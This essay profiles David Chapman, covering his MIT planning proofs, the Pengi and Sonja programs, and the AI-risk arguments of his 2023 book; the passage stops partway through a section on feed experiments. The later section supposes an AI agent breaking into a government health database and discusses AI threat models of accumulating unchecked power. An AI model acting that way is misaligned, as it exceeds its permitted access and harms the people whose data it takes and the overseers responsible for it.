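# David Chapman: from the planning proofs at MIT to "Better without AI"

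## The planning problem and Chapman's proofs, 1985 to 1987

David Chapman is a writer and former artificial intelligence researcher who publishes as Meaningness, the name of Chapman's unfinished online book about meaning, ethics and purpose. The book is one of several sites that Chapman, in *About my sites*, presents as parts of a single story. *Better without AI*, a web book Chapman published in 2023, argues that AI systems already in use are dangerous and that society should curtail them. Chapman worked at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1980s and proved some well-known negative results there, so the early work is relevant to how much technical weight to give the later warnings.

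Those results concern classical planning, the task of working out in advance a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, using a formal description of each action. A state is a list of facts, such as "block c is on block a". An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen. Its effects are an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true. All other facts stay the same. For instance, moving block x from z to y requires that x be on z and that nothing be on top of x or y. The move adds the facts that x is on y and z is clear, and deletes the facts that x is on z and y is clear. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced this format in 1971 with a program called STRIPS, and planning researchers still use its descendants. A planner that works from such descriptions alone, with no built-in knowledge of blocks or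 trucks, is domain-independent.

In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, Chapman (1985) recounts wanting a planner only as a component of a larger problem-solving program, and trying to copy NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti had built in 1975. After reading Sacerdoti's account four times and writing three misconceived implementations, Chapman had a program that worked but did not know why. Chapman then simplified the method enough to prove things about it, and the resulting planner was TWEAK. Chapman submitted this work as a master's thesis in January 1985 and issued a revised version as a laboratory technical report that November. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Chapman's paper of the same title in 1987, and later authors usually cite that version.

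### One step undoing another

Three blocks are enough to show the difficulty. Block c sits on block a, while a and b stand on the table. The goal is to have a on b and b on c. A planner may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose it takes the two parts of the goal one after the other. If it first puts b on c, a is at the bottom of the pile and cannot move. If it first moves c aside and puts a on b, b cannot go onto c because a is on top of it. Allen Brown devised the problem, but it is called the "Sussman anomaly" after Gerald Sussman, whose 1973 program HACKER could solve it only with what Sussman called a hack.

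Sacerdoti's way out was to leave the order of steps open for as long as possible. A plan under construction is then a partial order: some steps must precede others, and the rest remain unsettled. TWEAK handles the three blocks like this:

1. It adds one step for each goal, "put a on b" and "put b on c", with no order between them.
2. Putting b on c requires b to be clear, and putting a on b would spoil that if it came first. TWEAK adds a constraint that b goes onto c before a goes onto b. Chapman calls this kind of repair promotion.
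3. Putting a on b requires a to be clear, and c is on it. No step in the plan clears a, so TWEAK adds one: move c to the table.
4. Moving c requires c to be clear, and putting b on c would spoil that. A second promotion places the new step first.

The finished plan moves c to the table, b onto c, and a onto b. Chapman's worked example assumes that TWEAK makes the right choice every time. In general it has to search, backing up whenever a new constraint contradicts an old one. Chapman conceded that its breadth-first search took too much computation for general use.

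### The modal truth criterion

At every stage, TWEAK must determine whether a given fact will hold at a given point in a plan whose order is still partly open. Trying every order is impractical, since ten unordered steps can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Chapman's central contribution was a test that avoids this enumeration. The test determines whether a fact is "necessarily" true, meaning true in every completion of the plan, or "possibly" true, meaning true in at least one. A completion is the plan with all its steps in a definite order and all its blanks filled in, such as a step's reference to a block x that the planner has not yet chosen.

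Under the modal truth criterion, a fact p is necessarily true at a point s if and only if two conditions hold. First, either p is true at the start, or a step that certainly comes before s certainly makes it true. Second, there is no "clobberer", which is a step C that might come before s and might make p false. C is allowed if a further step W, certain to fall between C and s, makes p true again in every case where C made it false. Chapman called W a "white knight".

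The symbol □ means "in every completion", < means "earlier than", and ≈ means "is the same fact as". Asserting a fact means making it true, and denying it means making it false.

```
p is necessarily true in s  ⇔

   ∃t [ □(t ≤ s) ∧ □ asserted(p, t) ]

 ∧ ∀C ∀q [ □(s < C)  ∨  □¬denies(C, q)  ∨  □(q ≉ p)
           ∨ ∃W ∃r ( □(C < W) ∧ □(W < s)
                     ∧ □ asserts(W, r) ∧ □(p ≈ q → p ≈ r) ) ]
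```

Here s and t are situations, the states of the world before, between and after the steps.

Chapman needed the white-knight clause for plans like the following. Block a is clear at the start, a later step puts something on a block x not yet chosen, and a still later step clears x again. If x turns out to be a, the last step makes a clear, and if x is some other block, nothing ever covered a. Block a is clear at the end either way, even though a step that might have covered it came after the initial state, which was the only thing that certainly made it clear.

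The proof works by building counterexamples. If p has no establisher, Chapman puts every step that can follow s after it and fills each open blank with a new object, so that nothing before s makes p true. If there is a clobberer, he completes the plan so that the clobberer makes p false and nothing restores p before s. In the remaining case, a white knight follows every step that makes p false, and since a plan has finitely many steps, the last change to p before s leaves it true.

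The criterion also gives a planner its list of possible repairs. To make p true at s, TWEAK can rely on an existing step or add a new one. To deal with a clobberer, it can promote, require the clobberer's x to be some other block, or bring in a white knight. Woods (1989) works through a small example of each in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*. White knights turned out to be nearly useless as a repair, and Chapman's own program never used them. Because the criterion is exact, the only other repair is deleting a step, which Chapman argued is never necessary. The theorem about TWEAK as a whole follows from this. Any plan it returns solves the problem, and if a solution exists, TWEAK eventually finds it.

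### What Chapman proved about difficulty

For TWEAK's own simple actions, the time needed to check a fact grows only polynomially with the length of the plan. A plan of n steps has about n³ combinations of establisher, clobberer and white knight, and each combination takes a fixed number of quick tests.

That speed requires that an action's effects never vary with circumstances. Chapman thought this restriction crippling, and wrote that it and others like it made TWEAK "almost useless as a real-world planner". An example from David McAllester, Chapman's office mate, shows how the criterion fails without it. In the example, block d has room for two blocks on top, and a plan contains three unordered steps that put a, b and c on d. If b and c go on first, they fill d and leave no room for a. But neither step fills d by itself, so the criterion finds no clobberer.

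Chapman then proved that a fast replacement for the criterion is unlikely. If a step's effects can depend on the situation, deciding whether a fact is necessarily true in a partly ordered plan is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof, based on an idea of Stan Rosenschein's, turns a logical formula into a plan. The formula's variables all start out false, and each has a step that switches it to true. Further steps test the formula and, if it holds, record the fact "satisfied". The switching steps can come before or after the test, and only those that come before it make their variables true for the test, so every assignment of true and false corresponds to some ordering of the plan. If a switch falls in the middle of the test, a pair of marker steps makes that ordering count as satisfied automatically. "Satisfied"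 is then necessarily true at the end exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, so a fast check for plans would also be a fast check for logical validity.

Chapman also proved that the question of whether a plan exists at all is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The proof encodes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem. Facts record the symbol on each square of the tape, the position of the reading head and the machine's internal state. Each rule of the machine becomes an action, and the goal is to reach the halting state. A successful plan is then a record of the machine's run, so one exists exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing had already shown that whether a machine halts is undecidable.

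Chapman pointed out two weaknesses in this theorem. The construction needs an infinite starting state, because the tape is endless. Also, finding the plan requires no backtracking, so the proof shows that plans can be arbitrarily long but not that the search for them is complicated. A second undecidability theorem needs only a finite starting state, but its actions must compute their effects from the situation, such as adding one to a counter. This is enough for undecidability because a machine with two counters can imitate any computer.

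### What "proved planning intractable" gets right and wrong

Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016) gave the popular version of the result, that Chapman's mathematics ruled out any "feasible, general method" by which an AI could plan for "all contingencies". "General" is accurate, because no program can settle every problem that TWEAK's language can express, however fast the hardware. But the theorems don't involve "contingencies". They assume that the starting state is fully known and that every action works as described. The NP-hardness result applies only to checking an existing, partly ordered plan. If the steps are in a fixed order, a program can check the plan by simulating them in turn, even if their effects vary with circumstances. Chapman acknowledged this in 1985 but suspected that a planner working with fixed orders would need enough extra search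 to cancel the savings, a view that had some empirical support but no proof.

Chapman's later remarks are broader than his theorems. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, he described to Marick the whole theory that people act by reasoning out plans as "computationally utterly intractable" without heavy idealization. That is a defensible judgement on the machines and methods of the 1980s, but the thesis does not prove it.

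In *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) traced the undecidability to the possibility of infinitely many states. With finitely many named objects and no function symbols (which can generate endless new names, such as "the successor of x"), there are only finitely many states to search, so a program can always determine whether a plan exists. Chapman had left open the case of infinitely many objects and a finite initial state. Erol and colleagues showed that this case is decidable if actions have no delete lists and no negative preconditions, and undecidable with either. They also clarified that Chapman's second undecidability theorem is about effects computed by functions, not conditional actions such as "if the door is open, go through it", as some researchers had thought. Conditional actions make it NP-hard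 to check a partly ordered plan, but they don't change the complexity class of finding a plan.

Nau, in *On the Nature of Modal Truth in Plans*, found an error in Chapman's companion criterion for possible truth. Chapman had made this criterion by swapping "necessarily" and "possibly" throughout the original, and had called its proof analogous. The swap is valid only if p comes out true in some completion whenever its opposite is not necessarily true. But some completions cannot run because a step's preconditions fail, and in those neither p nor its opposite holds at the end. Nau proved that telling whether p is possibly true is NP-hard even for TWEAK's simple actions. The mistake had already misled at least one other researcher, Subbarao Kambhampati, who had expected to build fast algorithms on the faulty criterion. The criterion for necessary truth is still correct, and so is TWEAK, because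 necessary truth requires every completion to be executable, and in that case the swap causes no error.

Decidable planning problems can still be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) considered the simplest case, where actions mention only particular facts and contain no variables, and proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes, and researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than the NP-complete ones. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a plan may have to pass through exponentially many of them. The problem remains PSPACE-complete when every action is limited to two preconditions and two effects. Removing delete lists makes it NP-complete, and removing negative preconditions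 as well makes it solvable in polynomial time. A slightly modified blocks world is also easy, because a planner can always put every block on the table and rebuild from there.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

All of these results concern the worst case. If a problem is PSPACE-complete then, on the standard conjectures, every method is slow on some inputs, but this doesn't establish how often such inputs occur in a warehouse or a laboratory. Chapman saw this in 1985 and listed three responses: hope that the cases arising in practice are manageable, accept plans that sometimes fail, or give up full generality and equip the planner with techniques for recurring kinds of problem, such as the use of a limited resource. Chapman favoured the third and doubted that the first would work, but added that "the issue is an empirical one".

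Later evidence on the kind of problem that planning researchers write down has been more encouraging than Chapman expected. Many modern planners guide their search with a quick estimate of the distance to the goal. One old way to get an estimate is to ignore delete lists, as if steps never undid one another, which moves the problem towards Bylander's easy case. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested such an estimate on small problems, with solutions of at most twelve steps, from a logistics domain and two versions of the blocks world. Its ranking of the problems by difficulty had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by the length of the shortest plan, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

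Programs can now solve much larger problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including blocks-world tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. A checking program verified every plan.

| System | Tasks solved, of 360 |
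|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google language model) | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner, 2023 competition winner) | 234 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI language model) | 205 |
| LAMA (older classical planner) | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 (earlier OpenAI language model) | 0 |

When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. The classical planners ran on a single processor core, often finished within seconds, and used orders of magnitude less energy. Corrêa and colleagues also judge them decisively better at finding a shortest plan.

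Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) complicate that last point with a narrower test in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce shortest plans for blocks-world tasks with over 100 goal blocks, whereas LAMA began to fail or return increasingly long plans at around 25. In those tasks no two goal blocks shared a tower, so the tasks split into independent parts and a simple formula gave the length of the shortest plan. With two goal blocks in each tower, the goals interfered with each other, as in the three-block problem, and Gemini found a shortest plan in only 10 percent of cases.

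These results don't contradict the theorems, which never ruled out solving 245 tasks out of 360, but they do undercut the step from "no method works on everything" to "general planners are of no practical use". The benchmarks don't address another of Chapman's objections, because each task comes with a complete and accurate description of its little world. In the Nautilus interview, Chapman argued that nobody can supply such a description for making breakfast, where a spoonful of jam has no particular shape and half-squashed berries behave differently from the runny part. No complexity theorem supports that argument, and it doesn't need one. Chapman ended the thesis by wondering whether people plan in this way at all, or mostly improvise and fix what goes wrong. The next program, Pengi, which Chapman wrote with Phil Agre, did not use plans.

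## Pengi, the influence of Dreyfus, and the departure from AI

Phil Agre, a fellow graduate student of Chapman's at MIT, came to distrust planning by another route. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, a memoir of trying to reform the field, Agre (1997) describes looking for examples of planning in everyday life and filling notebooks with accounts of washing dishes and taking out the rubbish. Chapman helped him develop the method, which was to write down an episode in detail and name whatever recurred in it. After a couple of years, Agre had a picture of daily life that looked little like planning and that hardly anyone but Chapman could follow. He then sought out people who said they could explain what was wrong with AI, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They got him to read *Being and Time*, Martin Heidegger's 1927 book on everyday existence,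 and Harold Garfinkel's studies of how people keep ordinary social life in order. At first Agre could not understand either, because he was used to reading every text as the specification of a machine.

Chapman also credits Dreyfus. In 2017 he republished *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity*, a paper he wrote with Agre in 1986, on Meaningness with added notes. According to the notes, the two students had a photocopy of Dreyfus's commentary on Heidegger before its publication, and it was "the single biggest influence on our work". In Agre's telling, though, the notebooks came before the philosophy, and Heidegger gave the two students a vocabulary for things they had already begun to notice.

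### Activity first, planning second

Chapman and Agre took from Heidegger the idea that everyday activity is more basic than reasoning, whereas AI researchers had treated everyday action as a product of reasoning. People spend most of their lives using familiar equipment for some purpose, and they don't think about it while it goes well. An experienced driver, for example, can think about something else while driving. People deliberate when the activity breaks down. In the 1986 paper, Chapman and Agre describe two stages of this. Someone with too many things to do makes a schedule, and might begin to wonder about scheduling in general only if the schedule fails too.

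Chapman and Agre added a claim about mechanism that is not in Heidegger. They proposed that abstract reasoning uses the same machinery as routine action and is a patchwork of special techniques, most of them learned from other people. Making a plan would be one of those techniques, like alphabetizing a spice shelf.

Chapman's own examples come from everyday tasks. While posting about sixty copies of the planning report, Chapman peeled the backing off an envelope's gummed flap, slid the report in and sealed it. With the second envelope, the glue stuck to the report and damaged it. From then on, Chapman put the report in before peeling off the backing. A planner like TWEAK would need a precondition to order these steps, presumably "the flap is not sticky". But the precondition is false, because with luck or care the report goes in even when the flap is sticky. Chapman also hadn't known of any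 such rule beforehand. In another example, Chapman comes home with a bicycle and a load of groceries. The keys have to go into a pocket to free a hand for the bicycle, but they also have to stay out until the door is locked. Chapman pocketed them and took them out again later, which is a white knight of the kind TWEAK never used.

These stories make it plausible that formal preconditions fit daily life badly, but they are weaker evidence that people rarely plan. In *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, the doctoral thesis that followed, Chapman (1990) admits that he knows of no way to measure how much of life is routine and of no careful study of the question.

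In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) called the resulting position the "situated activity" view. It holds that people mostly improvise from what is in front of them, deciding again at each moment what to do, and that a plan is one aid among several. Agre also held that the everyday world is basically benign. He saw it as a web of familiar activities, whereas the planning tradition had seen it as a series of problems.

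### Pengo and Pengi

To test the idea, Chapman wrote a program that plays the video game Pengo, and Agre joined in the later stages. They reimplemented the commercial game on a laboratory computer. The player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes and bees. A bee that gets close enough kills the penguin by stinging it. Either side can kick an ice cube, which slides in a straight line and kills any bee or penguin it hits. The bees drift towards the penguin, change direction at random every few seconds, and kick a cube at the penguin whenever they are in position. A long plan is likely to fail because by the third step the target bee has moved or another bee has kicked the cube away.

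Pengi has two main parts. The first is a visual system built on Shimon Ullman's theory of visual routines, which are sequences of simple operations for getting a particular piece of information out of an image. As Chapman (1989) explains in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, the operations work on markers, which are pointers to places of interest in the image. A routine can place a marker on something with a given property, move it in a given direction, or check whether two markers coincide. The second part is the central system, a fixed circuit of logic gates and wires that has no memory and chooses the action. At each clock tick, it receives signals from the visual system and outputs three bits, which set the joystick and the button.

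A circuit this simple has nowhere to store a list of everything on the board. Chapman and Agre got round this with deictic representation, which identifies things by their current role for the agent. A conventional program would give two bees fixed names, such as BEE-34 and BEE-35, and keep track of each. Pengi instead uses the-bee-I-am-chasing, which may be one bee now and a different bee a few seconds later. The hyphenated phrase is only the researchers' label. It refers to a particular bee because the visual system is currently tracking that bee.

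Anything wired in about the-bee-I-am-chasing applies to every bee that fills the role, so Pengi has none of the blanks that TWEAK must fill in. But the program cannot reason about whether two things are the same thing. Agre gives a human example. Sitting outside a café, he put a coffee mug on a newspaper to hold it down in the breeze. When he picked the mug up to drink, the paper started to blow away. He had not connected the-cup-I-am-drinking-from with the paperweight, although they were the same object in two roles.

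### One kick

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) work through a position in which no ice cube lines up with the bee the penguin is after. One cube, however, could slide right until it stopped against another, leaving it directly above the bee. A planning program could handle this with four steps: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go to the top of the cube, kick it again. The program would then have to keep checking that nothing had spoiled the plan.

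Pengi may well make the same four moves without ever having listed them. Its visual routines look for arrangements that suggest an action.

| Arrangement on the screen | Pengi's response |
|---|---|
| A cube next to the penguin lines up with a bee, with no other cube between | Kick the cube |
| A cube lines up with a bee but is a short way off | Move towards the cube |
| No cube lines up, but one could slide to a stop against another and then would | Go to that cube, so as to kick it into place |

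At the start only the last row applies, so the penguin goes to the cube and kicks it to the right. A cube now lines up with the bee, and the penguin moves round to it. The visual routines then find a cube beside the penguin, a bee in line with it and a clear path between them. The circuit receives these findings as signals, its gates set the bit for the button, and the penguin kicks. Pengi makes this kick because a kick from there is likely to kill a bee, whereas a plan-following program would make it because it had reached step four. Pengi would do the same if the cube had been there all along.

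Agre and Chapman (1987) described Pengi as needing no "explicit models of the world". That is accurate if a model means a stored description that the program updates and runs forward. But the program still relied on the knowledge that a cube stops when it hits another cube and that this is useful, which Agre and Chapman built into its routines and wiring by hand.

Pengi played slightly better than Agre and worse than Chapman, who was an expert. It won now and then. It dropped one line of attack when a better one appeared and combined its moves in ways its designers had not foreseen. It also did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for.

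### Ginsberg's objection

In 1989 Matthew Ginsberg published "Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea" in *AI Magazine*. He mainly criticized Marcel Schoppers's proposal for "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every possible situation, but he extended the criticism to Pengi. In a reply in the same issue, Chapman restates the argument as follows. If an agent has n sensors, each reading yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of readings, and a universal plan has to assign an action to each. Thirty sensors already give more than a billion combinations, and a realistic agent would have many more than thirty, so its table of actions would be too large to fit in a head.

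Chapman, who had made similar arguments against planning, gave two reasons why this argument does not apply to Pengi. First, the count applies to arbitrary functions, in which the right action for one combination of readings reveals nothing about the right action for the next. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities, and a circuit that exploits them can be exponentially smaller than the table. Second, Pengi's actions depend on more than its current readings. Its central circuit has no memory, but its visual system does, because the markers stay where they are from one moment to the next. John Tsotsos had shown that, for vision, a small amount of such memory can reduce the circuitry needed from an exponential amount to one proportional to the number of pixels.

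Chapman backed this up with a new program, Blockhead, which he wrote in a day. Ginsberg had suggested that a universal plan could not cope with stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", because the number of arrangements explodes. Blockhead copies any stack it is shown, and Chapman demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its central circuit has 152 gates and uses five markers, which track the current place in the stack being copied, the next block needed, the top of whatever is piled on that block, the table, and the growing copy. To free a buried block, Blockhead moves the blocks above it to the table one at a time. It never registers which blocks those are, so it treats all arrangements that differ only in those blocks as the same situation.

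Chapman was right to reject the counting argument. It would also rule out vision, so it can't be sound, and Blockhead is a working counterexample on Ginsberg's own problem. Blockhead is weaker evidence about harder tasks, because its visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of analysing an image, and stacking blocks with a whole table to spare is one of the easy cases of planning. It doesn't show whether making breakfast also has enough structure for a small circuit, and someone would have to find that structure before building the circuit.

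Chapman thought other criticisms of Pengi were better. It works in only one domain, it does not improve with practice, and it cannot recognize some kinds of new situations. He attributed these faults to the program rather than to the research behind it, and hoped that a system able to learn skills would remove all three.

### Plans as communication, and Sonja

Chapman and Agre accepted that people use plans, but objected to treating a plan as a computer program that a simple mechanism carries out exactly as written. They saw a plan as more like instructions from a friend, which a person has to interpret sensibly on the spot.

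Their main example is a walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. Agre and Chapman gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions, and all three arrived without difficulty. The directions included crossing Essex Street, which had no sign near the crossing, and going left up the hill, where a fence forces a short detour to the right. They mentioned neither the fence nor a parking lot that a careless reader could mistake for the "first right". The walkers filled these gaps by looking around. Chapman and Agre concluded that a plan can be far simpler than the activity it guides, provided that its user already knows how to act sensibly. Such a plan doesn't have to be a complete solution to anything, so Chapman's complexity results would also be less of a problem.

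They also videotaped pairs of people playing cooperative arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once. There might be no doorway yet, or the second player might have to deal with a monster on the right first. Sometimes the only sensible turn was to the right, and the second player took it without comment, assuming a slip of the tongue. Anyone watching would agree that the second player had followed the instruction.

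Sonja, the program in Chapman's 1990 thesis, was an attempt to build a player of this sort. It plays a game called Amazon, in which a warrior moves through a dungeon, fights monsters and picks up useful objects. Sonja can play alone at the level of a competent beginner, but it can also take advice. In the thesis's opening example, one amulet is beside the warrior and two more are inside a room. The adviser says "Go in and get the amulet", and Sonja has to search the scene for one that fits. The nearest amulet is outside the room, so Sonja picks the lower of the two inside and sets off. A ghost blocks the door, and Sonja kills it without being told to. The adviser then says "Use a knife". A knife can open a lock or kill a monster, and no locked door is in view, so Sonja throws it at a demon. When Sonja is in the room and heading for the wrong amulet, the adviser says "No, the other one!",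 and Sonja turns round.

Here a few words work only because of what Sonja can see and can already do, which was Chapman's point about language. Sonja's handling of language is rudimentary, with almost no analysis of grammar. Like Pengi, Sonja is a hand-designed circuit for one game. An appendix to the thesis describes an unsuccessful attempt to add what was missing, a program for acquiring skills compatible with Sonja's design.

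### Dreyfus's verdict

Dreyfus was not persuaded by the work he had inspired. While packing for a move in 2022, Chapman found an old letter in which Dreyfus kindly explained that practically everything in the 1986 paper was wrong. Chapman adds on Meaningness that it took him at least a few years to see that the criticism was "entirely correct".

Dreyfus criticised Pengi in a 2007 essay, *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*. For Heidegger, a situation draws a skilled person directly into acting, without the person first identifying a thing by its function and then applying a rule to it. Dreyfus argued that deictic representation had turned functions into another kind of object for a program to detect. When a cube with the right function is near the penguin, a rule makes the penguin kick it, without any skill or learning. Dreyfus also objected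 that the programmers had decided beforehand everything that could matter in the game, so Pengi avoided the hard problem of how people tell what is relevant in an open-ended world.

This is a fair description of the program, and its makers had already conceded most of it. Chapman had pointed out the lack of learning in 1989, and Agre had written that the two of them chose Pengi's categories themselves. In his memoir, Agre adds a fault that Dreyfus did not stress. Pengi views the whole board from above and has no body or position, so anything on the screen might matter at any time, and the program constantly has trouble keeping track. Agre concluded that Pengi was not the clean alternative to conventional AI that he and Chapman had wanted.

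The verdict is too harsh if it suggests that Pengi achieved nothing. Chapman and Agre had offered it as a study of one part of improvised activity. It did show that a program can pursue goals in a fast, unpredictable game without constructing a plan, which many researchers at the time found hard to imagine. How far the approach could go depended on learning, which they never got to work.

### Leaving AI

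In his last proposal in the field, Chapman tried to start from learning. "Robots That Dance", which circulated widely in 1990, suggested teaching a robot to dance with people. Dancing appealed to Chapman because "there's no goal to be achieved", in the text quoted by Nautilus, and because people learn it by dancing with better dancers. Engineers usually made robots rigid and powerful so that they would behave like simple physical models. Chapman wanted a lighter, weaker and more flexible robot that would learn to control its own body through experience, as a child does.

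Chapman has given two explanations for the departure. In the 2016 interview with Nautilus, he gave technical reasons. Programming such systems by hand seemed infeasible for anything harder than a video game, and soon after the dancing proposal Chapman and Agre realized they could not yet turn their ideas about learning into working programs. Computers were not powerful enough. In the 2017 afterword on Meaningness, Chapman writes that he and Agre gave up the research mainly because of "personal circumstance", and that the wider movement faded through historical accidents "rather than intellectual flaws".

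Both explanations can be true, but the afterword makes the end sound more accidental than it was. The failed skill-learning program was a technical obstacle, whatever else was happening in their lives, and if Dreyfus's letter was entirely correct, the ideas seem to have had intellectual flaws too. According to the memoir, Agre had said everything that could be said by writing programs, and he became a social scientist.

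Chapman later founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company. According to Chapman's own biographical note, the closest thing to an autobiography that Chapman has written is an essay about becoming a character in *Boomeritis*, Ken Wilber's philosophical novel about artificial intelligence.

Chapman told Nautilus that his Meaningness writing draws on his AI research at MIT. He described pre-rational, rational and meta-rational stages through which adults may develop. People at the rational stage expect the world to conform to their systems, much as a classical planner requires it to. People at the meta-rational stage still use systems, but judge when and how far each one applies. In the same interview, Chapman sounded curious about deep learning and not yet alarmed, saying it would be "fascinating" to discover what it could and could not do.

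## Why the 2023 book holds that existing AI is dangerous

By 2023 Chapman's curiosity about deep learning had turned into alarm. Chapman's *Better without AI* (2023) is free to read on the web and is also available as a Kindle book and a paperback, dated 29 December 2023. After an introduction, its five chapters cover what makes an AI frightening, the disasters that current systems could cause, practical ways to prevent them, scientific progress without powerful AI, and the kind of future people might want. The book comes with Gradient Dissent, a more technical companion text on the defects of neural networks.

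Chapman places *Better without AI* between two fields. Chapman defines "AI ethics" as dealing with states and powerful companies that use current AI to sort people unfairly, especially where this repeats old patterns of discrimination. "AI safety" deals with hypothetical future technology that could cause human extinction. Chapman takes both seriously but writes about the "moderate apocalypses" between them. Chapman describes these as realistically likely disasters "up to the scale of our history's worst wars and oppressions".

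The introduction sketches how a catastrophe might come about. In this scenario, AI systems that nobody understands make more and more of society's decisions. Governments do things that make no sense to their own leaders, companies cannot follow their own strategies, and once-respected sources publish persuasive nonsense. People sink into helplessness, or they revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need to survive.

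Chapman's division of the field was rough in 2023 and fits less well now that many safety researchers study AI systems already in use. It also includes the claim that disasters in the middle range are likelier than extinction, for which Chapman gives no estimate. Elsewhere in the book he calls it futile to ask when an AI catastrophe will happen, because nobody has a coherent description of what would happen. His case therefore depends on the mechanisms the book describes.

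### Power rather than minds

Chapman thinks many stories about dangerous AI mislead by featuring a machine with a mind that forms its own goals and turns on its makers. According to the notes to *Fluidity*, a podcast in which Matt Arnold reads the book aloud, no one can explain clearly what would make a future AI exceptionally dangerous in a way that current AI isn't. People feel that intelligence requires some special ingredient, such as self-awareness, but they cannot say what it is or what it does. Chapman concludes that such qualities depend mostly on who is judging and have little to do with the risk.

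Chapman treats agency, the capacity to act on goals, in a similar way. Some critics dismiss AI risk and argue that machines cannot have real goals. Chapman replies that taking "real" agency out of a disaster scenario doesn't seem to make it any safer. One of the book's illustrations is a video of white blood cells that appear to be hunting. A bacterium is in the same danger whether or not the cell pursuing it has intentions. Chapman had earlier built a program, Pengi, that chased bees without a plan. He also warns that people who look only for human-like agents could miss systems that do comparable harm in inhuman ways.

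Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that people should worry about power. According to the chapter summary on Play Podcasts' *Fluidity* page, superintelligence is frightening "only insofar as it grants superpowers". On this view, a large amount of new, unchecked power is dangerous whether a dictator, a company or a machine uses it. People can therefore list the powers an AI might plausibly acquire and guard each one without first settling what a mind is. Chapman's clearest example is access to other people's computers. Many doom scenarios depend on it, and it is easy to get because few organizations have much incentive to take security seriously.

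In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier recommended Chapman on "scary AI". He had related worries about systems that affect the world physically and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw exposes every system of the same type. But he expected people to foresee new security risks long before they arrived.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, broke into a government health database. It would not need to be a superintelligence, and people could treat the breach as serious without first deciding whether the agent had a mind. Its power would be its access to a computer system, which is the kind of power Chapman singles out.

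But the same case shows a weakness in treating human and machine uses of power alike. After an ordinary break-in, investigators look for a culprit to punish, partly because punishment may deter others. Here the intruder would be software acting on its own. Better security would help, as Chapman says, but preventing a repeat would also require finding out why the agent behaved as it did. AI safety researchers have worked on that kind of question for years, and Chapman's first chapter gives readers little reason to pursue it.

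### Recommender systems and "Mooglebook"

Chapman's main example of AI that already has too much power is the recommender system, software that chooses what each user sees next. It works in a loop:

1. Websites and apps record what people look at, for how long, and what they do next. Chapman considers these databases a main resource for harmful AI.
2. A neural network uses the records to predict how a particular person will react to each post it could show.
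3. The software ranks the posts by those predictions and puts the highest scorers at the top of the feed.
4. The person reacts, which adds to the records. People who write posts, politicians and journalists among them, notice what spreads and produce more of it.

The ranking step is usually a weighted sum:

```
score(post) = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(repost) + ...
```

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will react that way, and each weight w is a number the company chooses. In the ranking code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023, the weights were 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. A post likely to start an argument could therefore outrank one that many more people would enjoy.

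Chapman argues that this loop changes politics, even though nothing in it refers to politics, because political anger holds attention well. The recommender shows fragments of opinion to millions of people and gives more exposure to the fragments that provoke a reaction. Users then combine and elaborate those fragments into ideologies, so the recommender does not have to compose them. Chapman calls these artificial ideologies and thinks they could cause social collapse, although nobody intended them.

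The book illustrates this with a story about "Mooglebook", an invented name for the recommender and advertising AI of the large technology companies, taken as one system. Mooglebook's purpose is to keep users engaged so that its owners can sell advertising. It does not hate people or want to rule them. Text generators let it produce provocative material tailored to each reader, instead of relying on people to write it. Its output drives people into political activism, and the resulting conflict escalates into a world war.

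Chapman made the story deliberately absurd, but the serious claim behind it is almost as strong. According to Play Podcasts' summary, the next part of the book covers scenarios in which AI weakens critical institutions until they collapse, and describes them as "not just likely, but well under way". Chapman adds that it may already be too late to shut down the AI systems responsible.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

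Researchers have tested parts of this loop by experiment, including the claim that ranking by predicted reactions favours hostility. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users in early 2023 with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the recent ones, and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Users said that the algorithm's political choices made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts.

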